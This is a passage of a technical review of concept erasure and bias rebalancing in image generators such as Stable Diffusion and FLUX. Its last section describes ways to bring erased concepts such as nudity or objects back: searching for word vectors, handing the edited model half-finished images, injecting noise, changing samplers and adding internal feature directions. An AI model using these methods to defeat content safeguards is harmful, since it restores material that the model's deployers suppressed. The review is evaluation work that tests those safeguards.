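Koulischer and colleagues tested dynamic guidance on small models of handwritten digits and of photographs in ten classes, with one class to avoid. When they required almost no images of the forbidden class, dynamic guidance kept the remaining images closer to the right mix of classes than negative prompts or Safe Latent Diffusion did. They also tried five prompts on Stable Diffusion 2. With the prompt "English breakfast", both negative prompts and dynamic guidance could remove the egg. When they used the irrelevant negative prompt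 "view of a skyline", the standard method still changed the breakfast, while dynamic guidance barely changed it. This test was small, and they didn't use an object detector to check that the unwanted items were gone. They also caution that the dramatic failure in one dimension may not carry over to images, which have thousands of dimensions.

The objection applies only partly to ESD. Its training images come from prompts for the concept, so at first most of them show it and pushing away from it is appropriate. But the copy being trained generates those images, and as it learns to avoid the concept, fewer of them show it, while the training target still pushes away from it. Dynamic guidance works during sampling, so a user with the weights can switch it off.

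### Choosing what to draw instead

Pushing a model away from a concept also doesn't specify what it should generate instead. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* that a red apple without the red could be a green apple, but "red" alone has no obvious replacement. Their method, SDD, therefore removes the push and trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt. This is the η = 0 row in the earlier table. A slowly updated average of the model's weights generates the training images and becomes the final model.

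Strong suppression evidently does not require a push. On prompts that named a country followed by "body", a detector flagged 74% of the original model's images as unsafe. The share fell to 11% with ESD-u at η = 1, 4.4% with ESD-u at η = 3, and 2.8% with SDD, which uses no push. SDD's FID was 17.4, about as good as ESD-u's at η = 1 (17.0) and better than at η = 3 (18.5).

An empty prompt is not a neutral replacement for a painter, however. Kim and colleagues asked for paintings in three artists' styles and used an image classifier to count how many still matched the artist and how many looked like photographs. Each cell gives the two shares in that order:

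| Artist | No edit | ESD-x, η = 1 | SDD | SDD with human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent van Gogh | 96%, 3% | 45%, 16% | 21%, 26% | 10%, 5% |
| Leonid Afremov | 100%, 1% | 14%, 25% | 10%, 8% | 9%, 3% |
| Edward Hopper | 98%, 2% | 64%, 7% | 40%, 41% | 20%, 28% |

When asked for Hopper paintings, the model trained with SDD produced photographs 41% of the time, because it had lost the concept of a painting along with Hopper's style. ESD-x left Hopper's style in 64% of images, a much worse result than its rating of 1.12 in the earlier user study would suggest. That study used less famous artists, whose styles the model had probably learned less thoroughly.

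For the last column, Kim and colleagues replaced the artist's name in training with a new word vector. They asked people to rank generated images by how strongly they showed the artist's style, trained a scoring model on the rankings, and fitted the vector to the 50 highest-scoring images. For nudity, they collected yes-or-no judgements instead of rankings, and the new vector also helped ESD-u at η = 1, cutting unsafe images from 11% to 2.4%. Some of ESD's failures therefore come from a poor description of the concept, not from the push.

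Other methods name a replacement explicitly. In the general form that Kim and Qi (2025) give in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, training minimises

‖ε_new(x, c_erase) − ε_old(x, c_target)‖².

If c_erase is "Van Gogh" and c_target is "artist", the edited model learns to respond to "Van Gogh" as the original model responded to "artist". Closed-form edits of attention weights use the same idea without gradual training.

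Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that the choice of target matters a good deal. They tested 25 types of object in five groups, including dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. When they mapped "English springer", a breed of spaniel, to an empty prompt, the model also became worse at drawing other dogs but hardly changed on most other objects. Two exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", which the original model already drew poorly and which came out worse whatever the team erased.

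In each group they then erased one object with seven different targets:

- A synonym did the least damage to other objects, but the erased object often remained.
- Unrelated objects did about as much damage as an empty prompt.
- A close relative gave the best balance, for example mapping "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel" or "garbage truck" to "moving van".

Bui and colleagues select targets automatically during training instead of by hand. At each stage, the method searches for a target whose image differs from that of the erased concept, which rules out synonyms. The target should also be one that the edit is currently damaging, which favours closely related concepts. The method then adjusts the model to map the erased concept to that target while preserving the target itself. The target can be a blend of several concepts.

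Replacing an erased concept with a close relative is easy to accept for dogs and lorries but more awkward for artists' styles. The style closest to one painter's is likely to be another painter's, and that painter may object too.

### Flow-matching models

Newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX family, use *flow matching*. The network predicts a velocity instead of noise. The velocity is the direction and speed at which a half-finished image should move to become a finished one. Training mixes noise x₀ with an image x₁ to get x = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, and the correct velocity is x₁ − x₀. If the noise is 1 and the image is 5, the halfway point (t = 0.5) is 3 and the velocity is 4.

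*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) left ESD out of its FLUX experiments on the grounds that a method based on predicted noise is incompatible with such models. The mathematics doesn't support this. The noise equals x − tv, which is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 in the example, so any target for the noise converts directly into one for the velocity v:

v(x) − η[v(x, c) − v(x)]

*FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes EraseAnything, a method designed for FLUX, as using a version of this target. EraseAnything also penalizes the model's attention to the concept's words, and trains small add-on weights instead of the whole network.

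That the formula carries over doesn't mean it works well. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) compared several methods on FLUX.1 Schnell, a version built to generate images in few steps. The table counts exposed body parts across the same 4,703 prompts, and gives recognition of objects as a share of what the unedited model achieved:

| Method | Exposed body parts | Erased objects still recognised | Other objects still recognised |
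|---|---|---|---|
| None | 602 | 100% | 100% |
| ESD | 419 | 55% | 55% |
| EraseAnything | 360 | 79% | 72% |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 201 | 4% | 19% |
| FlowErase-RL | 53 | 1% | 98% |

ESD reduced exposed body parts by only 30%, and it damaged other objects as much as the ones it was meant to erase. One likely reason is that the experiments used a guidance scale of 1, at which the guided prediction is the one the model learned. In the earlier example that would be (−0.1, 0.3), whereas a scale of 7.5 would give (−2.05, 1.6). Much of ESD's effect on Stable Diffusion 1.4 came from this amplification. The two models also differ in architecture and text encoders, so the guidance scale may not fully explain the results.

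*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) uses a chosen replacement and varies the strength of its correction. During sampling, it computes the difference between the velocities for the unwanted concept and for a safe alternative, and corrects the image only when the velocity for the user's prompt points towards the unwanted concept. This selectivity should protect unrelated images, but in the comparison above, recognition of other objects fell to 19% of its original rate. *FlowErase-RL* reports this figure from its own runs of the rival methods, and better settings might have improved it.

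FlowErase-RL trains the model on scores for finished images instead of pushing the noise or velocity. It generates several images for each prompt, scores them, and trains the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. For nudity, the score combines a detector's output with how well the image fits a version of the prompt without the nudity. Between these erasure steps, the model trains on unrelated prompts to preserve its other abilities, and it gets more of this training when the erasure is going well. The method's results on FLUX are by far the best in the table, but its performance varies with the model and the number of concepts. After it erased five objects at once, recognition of the other objects fell to 71%. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced exposed body parts from 743 to 29, but FID rose from 34.9 to 56.4, a severe loss of image quality.

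## Editing attention weights to erase or rebalance concepts

ESD needs 1,000 training steps to change how a model responds to a painter's name. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced later the same year, does this in under a minute without training. UCE uses a formula to compute new values for only the matrices through which the prompt enters the cross-attention layers. The same formula can rebalance a concept, for example so that "doctor" produces images of women about half the time.

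### Solving for the new matrices

Cross-attention turns each token's text vector c into a key, k = W_k c, and a value, v = W_v c. The image regions match against the key and receive the value. UCE replaces W_k and W_v in every cross-attention layer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The calculation is the same for both matrices, so W below stands for either.

The user supplies a list E of concepts to edit, each with a target output v*, and a list P of concepts to preserve. To erase an artist, the target is the old matrix's output for a replacement such as "art". To suppress nudity, it is the old output for an empty prompt. UCE chooses the W that minimises

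Σ_E ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖².

Setting the derivative to zero and collecting the terms in W gives

W = (Σ_E v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ)(Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹.

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole space, so UCE also preserves one vector along each coordinate axis. A later variant, *Empty SPACE* (2026), repeats a similar update to obtain matrices with many zero entries.

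In a two-dimensional example, the old matrix is the identity, and the edit should send (1, 0) to (0, 1) and preserve (0, 1). The first bracket then has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the second is the identity, so the new matrix equals the first bracket. It maps both listed vectors as intended, but it also moves an unlisted neighbour, (0.6, 0.8), to (0, 1.4). The neighbour loses its component along the erased concept and becomes 40% longer.

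Adding the neighbour to the preserve list helps only partly:

| Vector | Desired output | Neighbour not listed | Neighbour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), to erase | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| (0, 1), to preserve | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| (0.6, 0.8), neighbour | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.3, 1.1) |

No matrix can meet all three requirements in two dimensions, so the formula spreads the error among them. The text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, so a matrix can meet many more requirements there, but not an unlimited number.

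When there is only one edit, the formula shows how far any other vector x moves:

(v* − W_old c) × (cᵀK⁻¹x) / (1 + cᵀK⁻¹c), where K = Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ.

Every concept therefore moves in the same direction as the edited one, by an amount that depends on how much it resembles c. K measures how strongly each direction is represented in the preserved concepts, and its inverse reduces the weight of the most strongly represented directions. LEACE uses an inverse covariance in a similar way.

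### How many concepts one edit can hold

Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some of them and preserved the rest. They then generated images from ordinary photo captions and measured FID and the CLIP score, which rates how well an image matches its prompt (higher is better):

| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
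| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

The model could still draw everyday scenes properly after losing 100 artists, but by 500 it could not. The team suggests that a generator needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. A simpler explanation comes from linear algebra. If a matrix sends as many independent vectors to "art" as the space has dimensions, it must send every other vector to a multiple of "art" too. This already happens in the two-dimensional example, where every output is a multiple of (0, 1).

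The styles of artists who were neither erased nor explicitly preserved changed sooner. Erasing up to 50 artists barely affected these unlisted artists' styles, but erasing more than 100 began to change them noticeably. Even when the team erased only ten artists, it had to preserve about 500 others to keep the unlisted artists' styles almost unchanged.

UCE worked well on objects without a preserve list. Over the ten objects used to test ESD, recognition of the erased object fell to an average of 2.6%, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u. Recognition of the other nine was 79.8%, slightly above the original level, whereas ESD-u had lowered it by 15 points. The church, which ESD-u often failed to erase, remained in only 8.4% of images. These tests used ordinary prompts and did not try to recover the erased object.

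UCE was weaker on nudity, which a model can generate without being prompted for it. It reduced the number of flagged images by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. ESD's original paper reported an 83% reduction on the same prompts, so such percentages are hard to compare between papers.

### Rebalancing the people in a picture

A picture of a doctor usually has to show a man or a woman, so rebalancing aims for a balanced mix across many pictures. All pictures generated from one prompt share the same text vectors and differ only in their starting noise. An edit to the text's keys and values therefore has to change how often the noise leads to a picture of a woman.

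A simple model shows why the size of the edit matters. Suppose each image gets a score s + u, where s depends on the prompt and u is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the image shows a woman if the score is positive. Stable Diffusion drew women in 6% of its images of CEOs, which corresponds to s = −1.55. Adding 1.55 to s raises the share of women to 50%. Adding half as much raises it to only 22%, and adding twice as much raises it to 94%, which reverses the bias. A profession that starts near balance needs only a very small edit.

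UCE sets the target for a profession c to

v* = W_old (c + α₁a₁ + … + α_p a_p),

where a₁ to a_p are the text vectors for attributes such as "male" and "female". It finds the sizes α by trial:

1. Generate images for each profession on the edit list, and use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify the people in them.
2. If every attribute's share is within five percentage points of the desired one, move the profession to the preserve list.
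3. For the remaining professions, set each α in proportion to the difference between the desired and current shares. (The published algorithm has the subtraction the other way round, presumably by mistake.)
4. Solve for the new matrices, and repeat until the edit list is empty.

Gandikota and colleagues tested the loop on 36 professions, with equal shares of women and men as the target, and generated 250 images of each. Their measure is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone has the same gender. TIME, an earlier method by Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, uses a similar formula but protects all directions equally, with no list of concepts to preserve:

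| Profession | No edit | TIME | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Nurse | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Developer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Physician | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Writer | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Counselor | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Average of all 36 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

On average, the more common gender's share of the images fell from about 83% to 61%. Adding a preserve list to TIME lowered its average to 0.31, so the list accounts for more than half of UCE's advantage over TIME.

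However, the loop should leave every profession at 0.10 or below, and only ten of the 36 did. Counselors, writers and clerks ended up less balanced than before. This is probably partly because the preserve list penalises changes without forbidding them, so a profession that reaches balance early can drift as later edits accumulate. Estimating the shares from too few images would also stop the loop at the wrong point. Because CLIP both guided the edits and scored the results, the scores would not reveal any consistent error CLIP makes about gender.

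The result for "counselor" under TIME shows how editing one profession affects others. An edit large enough to rebalance "sheriff" also shifts every similar word. If "counselor" receives even a fraction of the shifts meant for several strongly male or female professions, it can end up far from its original balance.

### Race, and combinations of attributes

UCE can rebalance several racial groups at once. Gandikota and colleagues judged the results only by eye, because they considered automatic classification of race too unreliable. Their images look more diverse, but this is much weaker evidence than the gender results.

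They also found that attributes interact. Men made up 48% of the images for "a black person" but 96% for "a native american person". If an edit makes a quarter of a profession's images show Native Americans, 96% of them men, and the rest are evenly split by gender, the share of men rises from 50% to 61.5%. Ordinary adjectives carry bias too. The prompt "person" produced 50% men and "successful person" produced 88%, so balancing a profession's name doesn't balance every prompt that contains it.

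Balancing each attribute separately also says little about combinations. If half of the doctors are women and half are Black, all the women could still be white. Yesiltepe, Akdemir and Yanardag (2024), in *MIST*, try to balance such combinations directly. Their method relies on the marker that CLIP's text encoder adds at the end of every prompt. The encoder reads from left to right, so the marker's vector can summarise the whole prompt. If c_s is that vector for "a nurse" and c_g is the one for "a female nurse", MIST minimises

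‖W(c_g − c_s)‖² + λ‖W − W_old‖².

The guidance prompt can name several attributes at once, such as race, gender and glasses. For one pair of prompts, setting the derivative to zero gives W = W_old(I + ΔΔᵀ/λ)⁻¹, with Δ = c_g − c_s. This matrix shrinks the difference between the two prompts, so taking the edit too far would stop the word "female" from affecting the image even when a user wants it to. In practice, the team trains the matrices gradually and stops when the balance measured with CLIP reaches the desired level.

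On nine professions, Yesiltepe and colleagues report an average imbalance of 0.14 for MIST and 0.28 for UCE. The two methods probably started from different models, which makes this comparison less reliable. The UCE figures are identical to those in the 2023 UCE paper, but the figures for the unedited model differ. For hairdressers, Yesiltepe and colleagues report 0.96, while the UCE paper reports 0.74.

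For combinations, the team compared MIST only with unedited Stable Diffusion and found nearly equal shares in most cases. They caution that CLIP is biased too, especially about race. They also measured how much the images of unedited professions changed, pixel by pixel. MIST changed the images for all of these professions, though for most it changed them less than UCE did. Pixel differences don't show whether the professions' gender balance shifted.

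### Editing the prompt's embedding instead

The bias can also be reduced before the text reaches the attention layers. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) multiply every prompt's embedding by the same matrix. For image classifiers, they start with the orthogonal projection that removes directions such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". They then adjust it using pairs of prompts that should have the same meaning once gender is removed, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor".

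For image generators they drop the projection and keep only the correction, because they want to balance gender and not to eliminate it. With n pairs of embeddings (z_i, z_j), the matrix is

(I + (λ/n) Σ (z_i − z_j)(z_i − z_j)ᵀ)⁻¹.

This matrix has the same form as the one in MIST, which applies it to the weights instead. In practice, balancing a concept may differ little from eliminating it. If every pair of prompts differed by the same vector of length 0.5, the team's setting of λ = 500 would divide a prompt's component along that vector by 1 + 500 × 0.25 = 126. Real pairs differ less uniformly. For professions that the team had not used to compute the matrix, the average distance between the male and female prompts fell from 0.54 to 0.16.

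The effect on the images was modest. For those unseen professions, Chuang and colleagues report that gender imbalance fell from 0.412 to 0.354, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 0.71 (the maximum). The more common gender's average share therefore fell from 79% to 75%. Human annotators saw a somewhat larger change, from 83% to 76%. When Gandikota and colleagues tested the method on their 36 professions, this share was about 77%, compared with 61% for UCE.

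*BioPro* (2025) explains the shortfall. Projection makes the stereotyped gender less likely, but that gender can still be the more likely one. A prompt that doesn't mention gender may not correspond to s = 0 in the simple model above, because the generator has its own default for people of unstated gender. BioPro therefore adds one matrix that moves prompts towards the male embeddings and another towards the female ones. A text matrix needs no loop over generated images and covers professions that nobody listed.

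### Separating the target from what it shares

Several methods from 2026 try to erase a concept without damaging its neighbours. The need is clearest when the list of erased names is long. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, erased up to 100 celebrities and used a face detector to count how often each method still produced them. MACE trains the model, while SPEED is another closed-form edit:

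| Method | 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased | Other celebrities recognised, 100 erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 2.5% | 38.9% | 58.7% | 76.8% |
| MACE | 1.9% | 3.8% | 8.0% | 91.6% |
| SPEED | 3.2% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 92.7% |
| Orthogonal Concept Erasure | 0.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 94.4% |

UCE's capacity of about 100 artists refers to image quality, not complete erasure. With 100 celebrities on the erasure list, most images still showed the person named in the prompt.

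Orthogonal Concept Erasure multiplies the old matrix by a rotation (or a reflection) P, so the new matrix is PW_old. This preserves the lengths of outputs and the angles between them. Sun and colleagues argue that a concept's meaning depends mostly on direction, and report that halving the weights hardly changed the model's pictures of cats. To protect everything else, they average ccᵀ over all the tokens in a large set of image captions, which takes about three seconds and needs no hand-written list. They use this average as K in the earlier formula. Without the average, 6.7% of the celebrities' images remained recognisable, compared with 3.4% with it.

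However, a rotation can't fully replace one concept with another. In the two-dimensional example, the best rotation is 45 degrees, which sends (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) and the concept to be preserved, (0, 1), to (−0.71, 0.71). The two vectors stay at right angles, so the erased concept can never produce the same output as its replacement. For long lists, the method therefore moves the space spanned by all the erased names relative to the space spanned by their replacements, instead of matching names one by one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the result may land somewhere between concepts.

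They blame the failures of earlier methods on adding a correction to the weights instead of rotating them, but their results support this only weakly. SPEED, which adds a correction, left 5.2% of the celebrities recognisable, fewer than the 7.6% left by a version of their method that rotates the weights but still matches names one by one.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, change the values v during sampling and leave the weights alone. Their method, CARE, starts from the target's value t and a few values b from concepts to keep. It then removes the part of v along

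d = (B + γI)⁻¹ t, where B is the average of bbᵀ.

Suppose the first number in each value represents "cartoon character" and the second represents "Snoopy". Snoopy, the target, is (1, 1), another character, the one concept to keep, is (1, 0), and γ is 0.5, the setting used in the main tests. Removing the part along t leaves Snoopy with (0, 0) but changes the other character to (0.5, −0.5). CARE's direction is (0.67, 2), which points mostly along the second number. Using it turns Snoopy into a generic cartoon character at (0.6, −0.2), while the other character keeps most of its identity at (0.9, −0.3).

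On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CARE erased Snoopy slightly more thoroughly than AdaVD, which removes the part along t. CARE also changed images of Mickey Mouse less, with an FID of 4.43 from the original model's images, against 5.72 for AdaVD. But when Upman and colleagues erased both characters together, CARE left Mickey more recognisable. His CLIP score was 22.6 with CARE and 19.9 with AdaVD, compared with 26.6 in the unedited model.

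*OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal vectors into many separate features, few of which are active at once. It switches off the features for nudity to find which harmless features change most. During generation, it subtracts only the part of the nudity direction that is perpendicular to those harmless features. A detector found 5 exposed body parts in the resulting images, compared with 646 for the original model and 186 for UCE.

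Shi and colleagues also report an FID of 1.15, against at least 16.6 for every rival method with a listed value, but that gap is probably not real. They describe FID as a comparison with the original model's images. The UCE paper found 1.82 by that measure for its own nudity edit, while Shi and colleagues list 22.87. The rivals' figures look more like comparisons with real photographs.

UCE and Orthogonal Concept Erasure change the model's weights, whereas CARE and OrthoEraser, like negative prompts, act only during sampling. Newer models such as FLUX have no separate cross-attention layers, so Sun and colleagues edit the layers that feed text into the model instead.

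### Choosing the target ratios

UCE can target any ratio. Its experiments used a 50–50 split, which differs from the actual workforce in many professions. In the stereotypically female jobs that Contreras studied, an even split would more than double men's share of the images, while matching the American workforce would reduce that share. Labour statistics vary between countries and over time, and they partly reflect past discrimination. They may be the right target for stock photographs of the present workforce, while an even split might be better for a school poster about careers.

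Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let users select equal shares or a distribution proposed by a language model, with sources and a stated confidence. The system then adds demographic terms to copies of the prompt in those proportions. In tests with 36 prompts, the skin tones in the images shifted towards the chosen target. By contrast, whoever edits a model's weights sets one ratio for all its users.

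The overall ratio can also be balanced when individual pictures are not, as when half of the pictures of a hospital team show only women and the other half only men. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, found that applying one correction to the whole scene can make the people in a picture more alike than applying none. This happened with *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), a method that improves gender balance in FLUX's images of carpenters and judges. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön instead use the model's attention maps to locate each person partway through generation, then steer each one separately.

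### Prompts that already settle the question

UCE's edit to "nurse" also affects prompts that specify a gender, such as "a male nurse". The text vector for "nurse" in that prompt resembles the one in "a nurse", so UCE's matrices push both towards the same target. Because the edit is linear, it can't be disabled only for prompts that contain "male". Whether the image still shows a male nurse depends on the size of the push.

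Other methods check the prompt first. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that leaves a prompt alone if it already specifies the attribute, such as gender. For neutral prompts, it removes gender from the cross-attention output and inserts a chosen gender. This reduced the average gap between women and men by up to 87% across four image generators. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) edits the prompt's embedding. It reports balanced images for neutral prompts and fewer images of the wrong gender when the prompt states one. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reduces bias in generators that use a language model to read the prompt. For "a male art teacher", it keeps the gender and varies ethnicity, clothing and background.

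Historical prompts are harder to rebalance because they can determine who should appear without naming an attribute such as race or gender. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) recounts that in February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini produced Black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being asked to. *FairImagen* (2025) tested prompts for historical roles that only men held. Most methods still generated mostly men, but FairImagen's own method and one that rewrites the prompt inaccurately added women.

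*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* proves that accuracy and diversity conflict when a prompt has one correct answer. If every member of a historical group was a man, adding women to the images makes them more diverse but less accurate. The conflict does not apply across different prompts, so a model can generate accurate images of Vikings and also a diverse range of doctors, provided it can distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

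It is not always clear whether diversity conflicts with accuracy. In a user study, *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), some participants complained that diversity made images less accurate, but one welcomed an image of a diverse crowd worshipping Jesus because it seemed true to life. The study also discusses an image of the suffragettes that showed other parts of the movement's history without hiding its racism. It concludes that diversity has to fit its context, which a fixed ratio for each profession cannot ensure.

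## Testing whether an edited image generator has lost the concept

Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD and UCE mainly with ordinary prompts, which can't distinguish a model that has lost a concept from one that still has it but avoids producing it. Researchers have since tried to bring erased concepts back by searching for unusual inputs, giving the model a half-finished picture, changing its internal vectors and retraining it briefly. These tests often recover the concept, especially from models edited with UCE or ESD. It is harder to tell where the concept came from, because several of the tests feed some of it into the model.

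### Avoidance and removal

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) describes two ways an edit can stop a concept from appearing. In *avoidance*, the edit changes how the prompt steers the image, but the model may still be able to draw the concept. In *removal*, the edit makes images of the concept improbable under any prompt, without changing the steering.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose that without a prompt, a model draws a church 1% of the time, another building 9% of the time and something else 90% of the time. The prompt "church" multiplies these probabilities by 1,000, 10 and 0.01, and the model then rescales them to add up to 100%. An avoidance edit cancels the multipliers, so "church" has no more effect than an empty prompt. A removal edit keeps the multipliers but sets the probability of a church to zero. These are the results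 of prompting with "church":

| Model | Church | Other building | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 8% | 0.1% |
| After avoidance | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| After removal | 0% | 99% | 1% |

Counting churches alone would hardly distinguish the two edits. But if another cue, such as the outline of a steeple, made churches 1,000 times as likely, the model edited for avoidance would draw a church 91% of the time, while the model edited for removal would never draw one.

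When prompted for the erased concept, a model edited by avoidance also produces a mixture of unrelated pictures, while one edited by removal almost always produces a closely related concept. Lu and colleagues expect removal to do more damage to related concepts too. For example, an edit that makes churches improbable will probably also affect chapels and temples.

### Seven methods and four kinds of test

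Lu and colleagues ran their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects, including churches, French horns and garbage trucks, and three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). Image classifiers decided whether each picture showed the concept. Besides UCE and the two versions of ESD, they tested four other methods:

- *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training, so that the model becomes worse at producing images of the concept.
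- The *task vector* method trains a copy to draw the concept better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.
- RECE repeats a closed-form edit, each time targeting text vectors that still bring the concept back.
- STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

The table gives the share of images in which the classifier recognised the concept. The last column covers concepts that nobody had erased:

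| Method | Ordinary prompt | Fitted word vector | Half-finished image | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
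| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

**Input search.** The second column shows the results of searching for a new word vector that makes the edited model produce the concept. After UCE, this search raised recognition from 4.4% almost to the unedited model's level of about 78%. A different search method gave a different ranking of the erasure methods. It recovered the concept in only 26.8% of images after UCE and 7.2% after RECE, but it recovered 6.5% after gradient ascent, where the first search had found almost nothing.

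**Partial images.** For the third column, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model ran the rest. Models edited with gradient ascent and task vectors rarely turned the partial image into the concept, so the partial image evidently wasn't enough by itself to bring the concept back. UCE's 62.1% must therefore depend partly on something its edit left in the model. STEREO resisted well when the original model ran only five steps (3.2%), but not when it ran ten (21.2%).

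In another test, the edited model filled a hole in a picture of the concept. All seven methods scored between 62% and 69%, compared with 78% for the unedited model, but the classifier scored the whole picture, including the part the model hadn't drawn. When Lu and colleagues used CLIP to score only the filled area, ESD-u retained less of the concept than gradient ascent did (23.9 against 24.8, with 29.5 for the unedited model). This result doesn't fit a neat division between methods that make the model avoid a concept and methods that remove it.

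**Added noise.** The fourth test injects extra noise after each step, which lets the image drift off the path the edit steers it toward. Lu and colleagues made several attempts and kept the image that CLIP rated closest to the concept, which raises the success rate even without the extra noise.

The ordinary-prompt test used a sampler that adds no randomness after the initial noise. With a standard random sampler and the same kind of prompt, the concept appeared in 17% of images after UCE, 20% after ESD-x and 13% after ESD-u. If these figures come from single attempts, a user could bring back an erased object fairly often just by switching to another common sampler.

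Lu and colleagues also increased the strength of each edit gradually and looked at what replaced the concept. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to produce one consistent alternative, while ESD produced varied images, as expected from the church example. This sign is less useful for UCE because the user chooses the replacement, so a consistent one isn't evidence of removal.

On their project page, Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods make the generator avoid the concept without removing it. The evidence is strong for UCE and ESD, because every kind of test brought the concept back to some degree. The three methods that held up better in most tests did more damage to unrelated concepts, on which their accuracy was 52% to 60%.

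That damage might make a model seem to have lost the target when it has only become worse at drawing everything. But it can't explain the whole result for gradient ascent. Gradient ascent's accuracy on unrelated concepts was about 70% of UCE's, so general damage alone would have reduced UCE's 71.2% under input search to about 50%, whereas gradient ascent scored 0.6%.

### Adding a direction inside the network

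Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, leave the prompt and weights alone and change the network's internal vectors while it draws. They use the features found by sparse autoencoders to compare the original model with the edited one:

1. Give both models pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene. Keep the cases in which the original draws the cat and the edited model doesn't.
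2. Find 30 features that respond to the concept in the original model and respond much less in the edited one.
3. Combine these features into one fixed direction, using their strengths in the original model, and add it to the edited model's vectors as it draws new scenes.
4. As a control, assign the same strengths to randomly chosen features.

The audit covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts: four objects, four styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough usable cases. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if the selected features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. They tried two rules for choosing which layers to change. They recovered the concept under at least one rule in 21 of 23 object combinations but only 5 of 19 style combinations.

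The two newest methods in the audit, SPEED and SDErasure, were no better than older ones at erasing objects. In the stronger result for each object, the detector found the object in 69% to 100% of images. The bicycle result for SDErasure needs some caution, because random features also produced bicycles in 44% of images.

The low rate for styles doesn't show that the methods removed styles. Shi and colleagues also tested other directions of the same size. These are the average detection rates under the rule that recovered more concepts:

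| Direction added | Objects | Styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Random features | 4% | 1% |
| Features of a different concept | 4% | 9% |
| Selected features | 68% | 24% |
| Mean difference | 20% | 37% |

The last row uses the mean difference between internal vectors for prompts with and without the concept. It restored the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, which the sparse features mostly failed to do. A style may affect many features slightly, so a direction built from 30 of them would miss most of it. The five style cases that the selected features recovered were all of Seurat, who painted in small dots. Adding "pointillism" as a competing label changed the result in the two cases checked, so the detector may have responded more to dots than to Seurat's style.

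Shi and colleagues call the main results exploratory because some test scenes had already influenced the design of the audit and the totals combine the better results from the two rules. For a new test, the team fixed the procedure in advance and generated new images from a model from which UCE had erased cats. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images with the selected direction and in none of 48 with a random one. If both directions worked equally well, the chance of all seven detections coming from the selected direction would be less than 1%. But the 15% detection rate is far below the 76% in the main results, and it misses the team's threshold of 20 points.

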